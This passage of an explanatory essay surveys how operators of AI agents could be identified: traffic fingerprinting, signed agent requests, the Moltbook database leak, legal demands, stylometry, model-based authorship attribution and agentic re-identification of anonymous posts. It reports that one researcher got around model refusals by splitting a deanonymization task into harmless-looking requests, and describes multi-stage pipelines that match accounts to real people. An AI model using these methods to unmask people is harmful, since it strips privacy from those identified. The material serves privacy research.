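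In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded encrypted sessions with 50 specialized agents, including ones that answer medical questions or search research papers. Searching and then summarizing produces different bursts of data than generating an image does. Their system, AgentPrint, used these differences to identify the agent in each session, with an F1 score of 0.866.

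The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the mix of agents they used. With 12 broad occupational categories, the system's top three guesses included the right one for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations. For 49 real people, based on their preferences among agents, the figure was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right category 25% of the time. However, narrowing 12 equally likely categories to three provides only 2 bits of information, and an internet provider often already knows more than that about a subscriber.

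Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of the encrypted pieces of an assistant's responses to reconstruct 27% of the responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses 60,000 exchanges with models and 2,838 runs by teams of agents to test whether an observer can recognize the model, the type of prompt or the team's task. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) reports high accuracy at telling apart 15 styles of browsing on ten websites. Language models generated that traffic by acting out the styles, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on real people.

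*Detecting Shadow AI* also lists the drawbacks of traffic analysis. The observer needs a place on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, gets only a probable answer, and can't tell which program or user on a machine produced the traffic. For an operator who runs the agent at home, timing is the more realistic danger. If an investigator already suspects someone, records showing that their connection exchanged data with a model provider just before each of the agent's posts would strengthen the case, much as campus network records did against Eldo Kim. If the agent runs on a rented machine, it sends that traffic from the hosting company's network, and the home connection carries only the operator's visits to the machine.

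### Signed requests

Some agent companies now tell websites that their agents are visiting. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many other companies, announced a method for doing this, called Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since taken it up. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the group's September 2026 draft.

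The agent's provider has a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each time the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to sign a few items, including the website's name, the public key's web address, and the signature's start and expiry times. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the matching private key, or is a copy of one that did. A signature that covers only the required items doesn't cover the text of a post, so it doesn't prove who wrote the post.

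In practice, the signature usually names a vendor. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". According to OpenAI's help page, some website protection services recognize signed requests from its cloud browser under the entry "ChatGPT Agent", whoever the customer is. The directory entry for Cloudflare's browser service lists Cloudflare as the operator and marks the access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. In *The age of agents*, Lee describes this as a deliberate arrangement in which the end user directs the agent and the platform it runs on signs the requests.

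This is likely to continue for some time, since the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter puts authenticating the end user out of scope. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that the method still needs a format for delegation tokens, which could show on whose authority an agent acts. The draft doesn't provide anonymous authentication either, so operators would need another proposal to prove something without becoming trackable.

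An individual can also sign, by publishing a key at a personal web address. Every site the agent visits would then see the same address, and the sites could compare records. A domain name also usually has registration and payment records. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person can be used to track that person, and they say the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that is not meant to identify itself.

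A vendor's signature can still help someone trace an operator, because it shows which company to ask. If the vendor logs which customer started each session, the website and the time of the visit may be enough to find the account.

Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't participate. But websites are giving operators a reason to sign. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program that declares itself an AI, without proof, loses access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that would serve it if it claimed to be an ordinary browser. Anthropic's page-fetching program could access most of those sites. If more sites refuse unsigned agents, operators who want to stay separate from their agents will increasingly have to choose between signing through a large vendor, which links the signature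 to a customer account, and signing with their own key.

### The Moltbook database

These records are safe from outsiders only as long as the companies protect them. In January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz discovered that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Even before that discovery, Moltbook publicly showed which Twitter/X account had verified an agent, though an operator who wanted more distance could have used a burner account.

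According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a database key that would have been harmless if Moltbook had restricted which records visitors could see. Without those restrictions, anyone could use the key to read and change everything in the database. It held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, the names, X handles and email addresses of about 17,000 owners, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Fortune (2026) reported the same 1.5 million tokens, along with more than 35,000 email addresses.

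Wiz says that 29,631 of those 35,000 addresses came from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. The Reuters report in LexisNexis' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* puts the number of agent owners with exposed email addresses at more than 6,000. The two figures add up to a little over 35,600, which agrees with the published total. The Reuters figure also suggests that the database had email addresses for only about a third of the 17,000 owners.

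For those 6,000 or so owners, the new information was their private email addresses. Anyone who copied the table could have identified an operator who had verified an agent through a burner X account but registered with an everyday email address. Some of the private messages also contained OpenAI keys in plain text, and OpenAI could connect each key to a customer.

The exposure also made posts from those days weaker proof of what an operator's agent wrote. A stranger with an agent's token could post as that agent, and Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts.

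Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31. Moltbook secured the owners' table within an hour and a half and the last table by 01:00 on February 1. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault. The published accounts do not establish whether anyone else kept a copy of the data.

### Legal demands

A court or the police can get records without a breach by demanding them from one company after another. In the example of Tessel and Marrowby, they could get the recovery number from the email provider and then ask the phone company whose it is. No single company needs to have all the information, but one missing record can prevent them from identifying the operator.

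Investigators already use such demands on AI companies. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed to be the first known federal search warrant for an OpenAI user's data. A man suspected of running child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, and investigators used the warrant to request information about whoever had entered them. Investigators usually start with an account and request its contents, but here they had a few pieces of text and wanted to find the account that had produced them. They could trace an AI agent's public posts the same way if its provider still has the request that generated them. In this case they did not need OpenAI's answer to identify a suspect, because he had also told the undercover agent a good deal about his life.

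Some model providers now collect more identifying information from customers than a card number. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that requires organizations to submit a government-issued ID before using some of its more advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. An invented account name doesn't hide the identity of a customer who completes this check from OpenAI.

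An American appeals court has considered who is acting when an agent visits a website. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win under federal and California hacking laws, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon's customer accounts.

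On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. Techdirt quotes the court's conclusion that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes its holding that a customer who sends the assistant to Amazon is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion right both legally and technically.

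The court did not say that the customers had broken the law, and it did not order anyone to name them. Amazon knew who they were because they had logged in to their own accounts. The ruling matters more for an operator whose agent uses a burner account, because a website that believes the agent accessed it without authorization now has less reason to sue the agent's vendor and more reason to identify the operator.

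It is still unclear how far the ruling extends. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court answered it on the facts presented, which involved a person telling an assistant what to do on a particular site. An OpenClaw agent that runs every half hour and picks its own next step may visit a site its operator never thought of. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to have broken the same law when their models got into other companies' systems during tests, in part because the law requires intentional access. By that reasoning, a website could trace an agent to its operator and still have no hacking case against them if they didn't intend the access.

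## Can writing style connect an agent's text to its operator?

An observer can read what an agent publishes without a subpoena or a leaked database. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, attributes texts to authors using habits of wording, punctuation and sentence structure that writers rarely notice. It can work very well on text that people write themselves, but an agent's posts are harder to attribute to its operator because a language model picks most of the words.

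### How stylometry works

An analyst starts by choosing features, which are things to count in a text that differ between writers and depend little on the subject. Function words such as "the", "of" and "because" are the classic choice, since people use them whatever the topic. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Their relative frequency gives a little information about the writer, typically less than 1 bit, so a useful profile combines many such features. Short sequences of characters capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. Syntactic features describe how someone builds sentences, such as how often they put one clause inside another.

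A long text contains more of every word than a short one, so the analyst converts word counts into rates. Very common words would still swamp the others, so the analyst then normalizes each rate by subtracting the word's average rate in a reference collection and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate varies between texts. If "the" makes up 5.5% of a text, and the reference texts average 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the text scores 0.5 for "the".

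The remaining step is to compare the scores of two texts. A standard measure is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. It is the mean absolute difference between the standardized word frequencies. If one text has the scores a₁ to aₙ for n words and the other has b₁ to bₙ, then

Delta = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

Suppose an anonymous post scores 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2 for three words. Anna's known writing scores 0.4, −0.8 and 0.1, and Ben's scores −0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The distances are

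Anna: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.13

Ben: (1.1 + 1.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 1.17.

The post is much closer to Anna's writing, though a real analysis would compare far more than three words. Someone always has the lowest Delta, even if the real author isn't among the candidates, so a careful analyst sets a cutoff and names nobody if the best match is too distant or the runner-up is almost as close.

Newer systems learn the features from examples instead of relying on people to choose them. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author get similar embeddings and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. To attribute a text, the analyst averages the embeddings of each candidate's known writing and picks the candidate whose average is closest to the text's embedding.

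It is harder to tell whether an embedding reflects style or subject. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, checked this by shuffling the words of each text, which destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary. This cut the accuracy of LUAR, a widely used authorship model, from 71% to 20.5%. A general-purpose embedding model's accuracy fell only from 38.5% to 36%, so it had been relying mostly on what the texts were about.

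### Blogs and code

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, showed that stylometry could work on a large pool of authors. They collected 100,000 blogs, removed three posts from one of them, and had a program rank all the blogs by how well they matched those posts. The program used about 1,200 features, chosen to depend as little as possible on topic. Its top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time.

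When the program was allowed to give no answer, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 20% to over 80%, but the share of all authors it correctly identified fell by half, to 10%. Across all 100,000 blogs, that would mean about 10,000 correct names, up to 2,500 wrong ones, and no answer for the rest.

Linking an agent to its operator is usually harder, because the two write in different places for different readers. Narayanan and his coauthors tested a similar case with about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by the same person. When they removed one blog of a pair and searched for the other, accuracy fell to about 12%. Abstaining raised precision to over 50%, again with half the recall. Narayanan points out that a new context changes more than the topic, since people also write more formally or more emotionally in some places than in others.

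Programming style can be even more distinctive. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues used entries to Google's Code Jam contest. Everyone in the contest solves the same problems, so differences in the code mostly reflect the programmer. Besides counting words and spaces, they converted each program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements fit inside one another. They took nine short programs from each of 250 people, trained a classifier on eight and tested it on the ninth. It identified the right person 95% of the time when everyone had solved the same nine problems, and about 93% of the time among 1,600 people.

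Changing the indentation or variable names would not have hidden these programmers. In a test with 62 people, syntax tree features alone gave 96% accuracy, compared with 89% for all the other features together. A follow-up paper, *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015), found that enough of the style remains in the executable program to identify its author.

Contest entries are easy to attribute, though, because each has one author, no employer imposes a house style, and the right person is always among the candidates. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested 420 files by people who were not among the 30 candidates. The classifier still assigned each file to a candidate, but never with more than 14.7% confidence, so a cutoff of 15% rejected them all. Code from an open-source project would be harder to attribute, because several people may have edited the same file.

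### Language models that name authors

By 2025, researchers were also using language models to identify authors. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes one method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time, and another that picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, using one code sample from each. These methods still needed a list of candidates and samples of their work.

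In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote it. The model named her, she reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She got the same result for the column on a friend's computer and through the API, so it is unlikely that the model identified her from her account.

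Other writers have tested Claude on their own work. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle reports that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. According to Werd I/O's *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, the model named the site's author from text on his usual topics but not from a short story. The model did not correctly identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, but it sometimes named a mutual friend instead. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from the groups they belong to. If so, a wrong answer can still point an observer to the right circle of people.

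Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested the same ability on a much larger scale, without web access, candidate lists or writing samples. One of the researchers had been a program co-chair of ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews that had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised accuracy on a sample from 55% to 76%.

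Fable 5.2 was much more likely to identify people who had published a lot. It gave the right username for 31% of recent comments on the forum site Reddit. The figure was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year and 2% for those with none. It correctly attributed 4% of stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads and every story by writers with over 10,000 ratings there. Desai and colleagues could predict these results by asking the model to rate how familiar it was with a name. It identified none of the reviewers it rated 0 out of 3, but correctly attributed 76% of reviews by those it rated 3.

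An operator who has published little is still fairly hard to identify from writing style. Deleting old posts doesn't solve the problem for an operator who has published a lot, because it doesn't affect models that have already learned from them. Even if a model links an agent's post to a Reddit account, someone still has to find the account owner's legal name.

These models also give a confidence with each answer, so a user can discard the less confident ones. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. A high-confidence match would be strong evidence against someone who wrote the text unaided, but the texts in these tests came mostly from people who had not tried to disguise their writing.

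A model can use a text's content as well as its style to identify the author. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about the topic of each of 34 recent research papers and asked it for two researchers who worked on that topic. One of the two was a real coauthor for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to name an author, it was right for 76%. Much of the identifying information was in what the papers said. Lermen and colleagues likewise treated writing style as one clue among several, alongside facts and interests.

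The reasons a model gives for naming an author don't establish how it arrived at the name. Piper called some of these explanations "absolute nonsense". Desai and colleagues used a search-equipped model to check thousands of factual claims in such explanations, and of the claims it assessed, it marked 95.9% as supported. But even a true remark about a text may not be what led the model to the name.

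### The search for Satoshi Nakamoto

Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, should be a good test of how well writing style can identify an author. Nakamoto left a technical paper, emails and source code, and many of the people suspected of being Nakamoto have written a great deal under their own names.

In April 2026, the New York Times published an investigation by John Carreyrou that identified Satoshi as Adam Back, a British computer scientist who invented Hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin. Back denied being Satoshi. Bitcoin Institute (2026) reports that Carreyrou spent 18 months on the work and compared messages from three mailing lists, one devoted to Hashcash. According to Brave New Coin, Back and Satoshi both put two spaces after a full stop, used British spellings and switched between "e-mail" and "email". Satoshi's writing contained 325 distinct hyphenation errors. Back shared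 67 of them, and the next closest suspect shared 38.

That apparently large gap means little unless the comparison corrects for how much each suspect wrote, because Back had been very prolific and anyone who writes more has more chances to make a given mistake. Investigators also need to choose the features in advance. Otherwise, an investigator who already suspects someone can search a large archive for peculiarities that the suspect and the anonymous author share and ignore the ones they don't. Fortune (2026) thinks this kind of confirmation bias led Carreyrou astray.

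The Times also asked a computational linguist, Florian Cafiero, to compare the Bitcoin paper with academic papers by 12 suspects. Amuse on X reports that Back came out closest, but that Cafiero found him and Hal Finney "barely distinguishable". When Cafiero adjusted the method, other suspects moved ahead of Back. He was right to call both results inconclusive, because ranking 12 people always puts one of them first, and these 12 had similar interests and technical vocabulary.

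A message signed with Satoshi's private key or a movement of Satoshi's bitcoins would be better evidence, because either would show control of something that belonged to Satoshi. Unchained notes that the report includes neither. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who knew many people from the same circles, remained undecided. In *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that the article was "convincing, but it's written to be convincing".

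Earlier attempts had already done harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Newsweek wrongly named a Californian called Dorian Nakamoto in 2014, and that an HBO documentary wrongly named a Canadian developer in 2024. Unchained reports that threats forced the developer, Peter Todd, into hiding. Writing style can be a reasonable basis for suspecting someone, but in this case it did not lead to proof, even with a large body of writing and a determined investigator.

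### Whose style does an agent write in?

When an agent writes a post from a brief instruction, most of its stylistic habits come from the model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. It correctly identified which model wrote a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference was in vocabulary. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses.

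An operator can't easily remove these marks by asking for a different format. Instructing four smaller models to write plain text without lists or bold type lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. A persona file that asks for a cheerful tone probably leaves many of the model's habits in place too, though Sun and colleagues did not test one.

More recent models are also recognizable, at least by maker. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of the texts from other companies' models. It attributed nearly all the texts from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. It identified the exact version for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's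 Behind the Text?* that existing methods often become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and on newer versions of a model. Someone can also deliberately disguise a text's source, according to *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026).

Even perfectly identifying the model from its writing would reveal little about the operator, because millions of people use each company's products. The same is true of identifying a model by its browsing. An operator's technical settings don't stand out much either. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart responses from one model under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words, and were right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

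The peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' study provide more direct evidence of how easily a person can be identified when a model does the writing. A reviewer who has a model write a review is in much the same position as an operator whose agent writes a post. A commercial detector labeled 770 of 1,559 signed reviews from open-review journals as AI-generated. The models tested could name the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those, while Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of the rest. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, since reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, and the detector may have mislabeled some reviews.

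A model can also write in somebody else's style. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and a community, and asked it for two comments in that person's style. The model called 166 of these accounts familiar and had also recognized them from real comments. For 45% of those 166, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the person. So an operator could have an agent write like a well-known blogger, and an observer who trusted the style would wrongly identify the blogger as the operator.

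### What may survive of the operator

Some of an operator's own words can still reach the public, most obviously from persona files and other instructions, which operators often write by hand. In *Claude knows who you are*, the blogger Patrick Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, reports that Opus 4.7 identified him from custom instructions he had written for Claude, even after he removed his location and some of his most distinctive preferences. An agent's instructions are normally private, but the agent may quote them in a post or copy a favorite phrase, and an operator may publish the file to show how the agent works. Unusual punctuation and spelling, which were also clues in the MJ Rathbun case, can become public in the same way.

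Operators also paste in their own writing. A paragraph from an old email, reproduced word for word, has the operator's full style, and 125 words were enough to name Piper. Edits leave smaller traces, but an operator who rewrites the opening of every post gives observers a growing collection of human sentences, which can reveal far more than a single text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit experiment in which the right author was among the top eight guesses 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

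In code, an operator's habits could survive in the names of variables, files and branches, especially if the agent starts from a project the operator wrote or follows the operator's list of conventions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues included names among the features they counted but found syntax more distinctive, and an agent supplies most of the syntax itself. The contest entries they studied date from 2008 to 2014, before models wrote programs, so they can't show how much of an operator's style remains in an agent's code. A rare name may also connect the code to its operator because anyone can type it into a search engine.

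When the ideas in a post come from the operator, they are the hardest part for a model to replace. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had written a document's prose and who had come up with its ideas. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as human in 99.3% of cases. This doesn't identify whose ideas they are, but it means a person's contribution remains noticeable after their wording is gone. Luo and colleagues also found that agents on Moltbook tend to resemble their own operators in both style and interests.

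### Does rewriting disguise an author?

Piper suggests that people who want to stay anonymous may have to let an AI rewrite everything they post. An operator who drafts posts for an agent could do this easily. Malik and Awan tested this kind of rewriting on blogs, emails from the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles. They trained LUAR and a simpler classifier, which uses sequences of characters and words, on each author's original writing. Then they had a small language model rewrite other texts by the same people "for clarity and professionalism" and checked whether the programs could still identify the authors.

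| Texts | Authors | Right by chance | LUAR, original → rewritten | Simpler classifier, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
| Email | 20 | 5% | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% |
| News | 25 | 4% | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

Rewriting hid the bloggers from LUAR quite well, and two commercial models had nearly as large an effect. Rewriting did almost nothing to hide the journalists. Each covered a fixed subject, and the rewritten articles were still about that subject. An agent that writes only about mapping software is in the same position if its operator also writes about mapping software under their own name.

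Light editing does little to hide a writer's style. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the simpler classifier's score on the blogs by just 5 percentage points. An operator who writes every post and has the agent tidy it up is still publishing in their own style.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, helps explain why heavier rewriting works. Three leading models rewrote 300 personal stories, and all three changed them in the same direction, with fewer function words, contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Different authors therefore ended up sounding more alike. Matching by style could connect at most 14.3% of one model's rewrites to their originals, and it did little better than chance for the other two models. Asking for a rewrite that kept the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller, but they still went the same way.

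Malik and Awan also tested whether combining several posts by one person makes the writer easier to identify. With 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough for LUAR to identify everyone, while accuracy on rewritten posts leveled off at about 50%. They conclude that combining posts does not recover the lost identity. But 50% is still ten times the 5% expected from guessing, so the result offers an operator only limited reassurance.

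Their attacker was also fairly naive, because both programs learned only from original writing. An attacker who suspected rewriting could run each candidate's known writing through the same model before comparing, which would remove some of the difference that rewriting introduces. Malik and Awan did not test this, but in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study of browsing agents, retraining did overcome the random delays.

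Ma and colleagues argue against rewriting posts one at a time, because small habits that survive in each post add up over an account's history. Their system generates several versions of every post and chooses among them by considering the whole account, preferring versions that make one half of the account's posts look less like the other half and more like other people's posts. In their tests, this made accounts harder to link than earlier methods did, and the advantage held as the number of posts grew.

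Paraphrasing is less effective at hiding a writer who is already familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues explicitly instructed Gemini 4 Argon to paraphrase texts so that the author's style was less identifiable. Opus 5.5's accuracy in identifying authors fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on research papers, where the content reveals so much about who wrote them. Given 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of them before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterward.

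## Can accounts be matched by what they say?

A paraphrase changes an author's wording but usually keeps the subject. If someone mentions a small town, a rare illness and a discontinued camera, those details describe the same person however the post is worded. An observer can compare the facts in an account's posts with what real people have published about themselves, whatever the account's writing style. This could link an agent to its operator even if a model wrote every word, as long as the posts include some facts about the operator or some of the operator's interests.

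### The Netflix Prize attack

A well-known early attack of this kind used film ratings. In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to predict what people would like. It said it had removed everything except the ratings and their dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record and see what else they had rated.

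Their program compares the few ratings the outsider knows with every record in the data. Each film in common adds to a record's score, and adds more if the star ratings and dates are close. Obscure films count for more than popular ones because fewer subscribers have rated them. If the best score exceeds the second best by no more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores, the program reports that the person isn't in the data. This check was necessary because Netflix had published the records of only about 1 subscriber in 8.

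Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings were enough if the dates were right to within three days. Someone could learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with public ratings from the film site IMDb, whose terms limited them to a few dozen users. They found very strong matches for two users but could not confirm either, and presented this part as a proof of concept.

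Film ratings are unusually easy for an attacker to match. Each record contains a film, a rating and a date, so a short formula can compare any two records. Forum posts have no fixed format, and one might call a film overrated in the middle of a complaint about babysitters. A person had to read each post and infer facts about the writer, which was too slow to do for thousands of accounts.

Language models can do this reading and can also carry out the old attack without a special formula. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents 1,000 Netflix records and plain instructions to find the one that matched a few noisy ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

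Ko and colleagues then studied search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and had an agent search the web for the people behind them. It identified 10 whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers had picked promising histories, 10 in 40 is not an estimate for AOL users in general.

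### Searching the open web for a name

The simplest way to use a language model to identify an account's owner is to describe the account to an agent and ask it who the owner is. Lermen and colleagues did this in the Hacker News experiment described earlier. Their agent correctly named two-thirds of the users, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers had removed anything that would lead directly to the person in a search engine, such as personal websites, usernames and the names of projects they had founded, but left in employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

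The same agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. It identified 9 of 36 people from a forum about careers in software and got 1 wrong. Lermen and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many posts that discussed software work in general without naming an employer or a project.

All of these people had made their identities public somewhere, but the participants in a set of interviews released by Anthropic had not done so in the interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 conversations, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which a scientist seemed to describe published work and had a model search for that work. Six of the interviews led to a specific publication, and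 each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the six publications were theses, which point to one person because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors leaves a short list of people the participant could be.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers accepted 9 and rejected 2 because the interview contradicted the person's academic record. They had to judge the matches by hand, without confirmation from the participants, so they call the true success rate uncertain. Li had also checked matches by hand, comparing methods, timelines and the make-up of research teams. Li rejected a seventh match because the scientist's main project had apparently not been published yet, and warned that more interviews would become identifiable as more papers came out. Similarly, an agent's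 posts about an unfinished project may not identify the operator until they announce the project under their own name.

When researchers extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, the success rate was far lower than among the scientists who had described a publication. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) found evidence pointing to a person or a small group in 53 of them. In a later attempt, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) produced 43 matches that passed several rounds of checking, or 3.4% of the interviews. After a standard tool replaced names and similar identifiers in the 53 interviews, three attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. Wen and Li explain that a job, a project and a span of years can identify somebody even in a sentence with hardly any names.

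Wen and Li made up 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so that they could check whether each identification was correct. They removed the names and blocked search results from the forum that hosted the sessions. The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, so a company's rules about what its models may answer would not have stopped them.

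The models' stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. For six of the setups with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high or very high confidence. The hard part was finding a page that named the person. When such a page appeared in the search results, the models answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best setup found one for only 53% of the interviews. An operator who appears on few public pages is therefore harder to identify this way. The people interviewed had all sought attention on Reddit, and Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the general population.

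Newer models are much better at this. Wen and Li sampled 143 interviews from those that at least one setup had solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. Later models may therefore be able to link posts to people when current models can't.

Models' refusals offer only limited protection. Li got around safeguards by dividing the work into requests that looked harmless. When Ko and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 only for an ordinary analysis in an artificial test, without mentioning identification, it still linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

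### Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate

A web-searching agent's performance is hard to measure because the agent depends on a search engine the researchers can't inspect, and it gives a single result instead of showing how precision changes as the attacker becomes more cautious. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that compares two fixed collections of accounts. An account the attacker wants to match is a query, and the accounts that might match it are the candidates. The system works in four stages.

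In the Extract stage, a model reads a person's posts and writes a short description of them. For Reddit, it first throws out comments that reveal nothing about the writer. It then lists traits that are unusual and likely to last, such as "lives in Portland" rather than "is looking for a job." One invented example in the paper describes a pediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons and brews mead.

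The search step turns each description into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that newer stylometry uses, except that it represents the person's traits instead of their style. It then finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This takes little enough computation to do for tens of thousands of accounts, but the right account is often near the top of the list without being first. In one experiment, it was first for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%.

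In the Reason stage, a model reads the descriptions on this shortlist and picks the most likely match. In some experiments, a more capable model then checked the choice. A model can detect, for example, that two reviews praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene, which is better evidence of a match than both people having watched the film.

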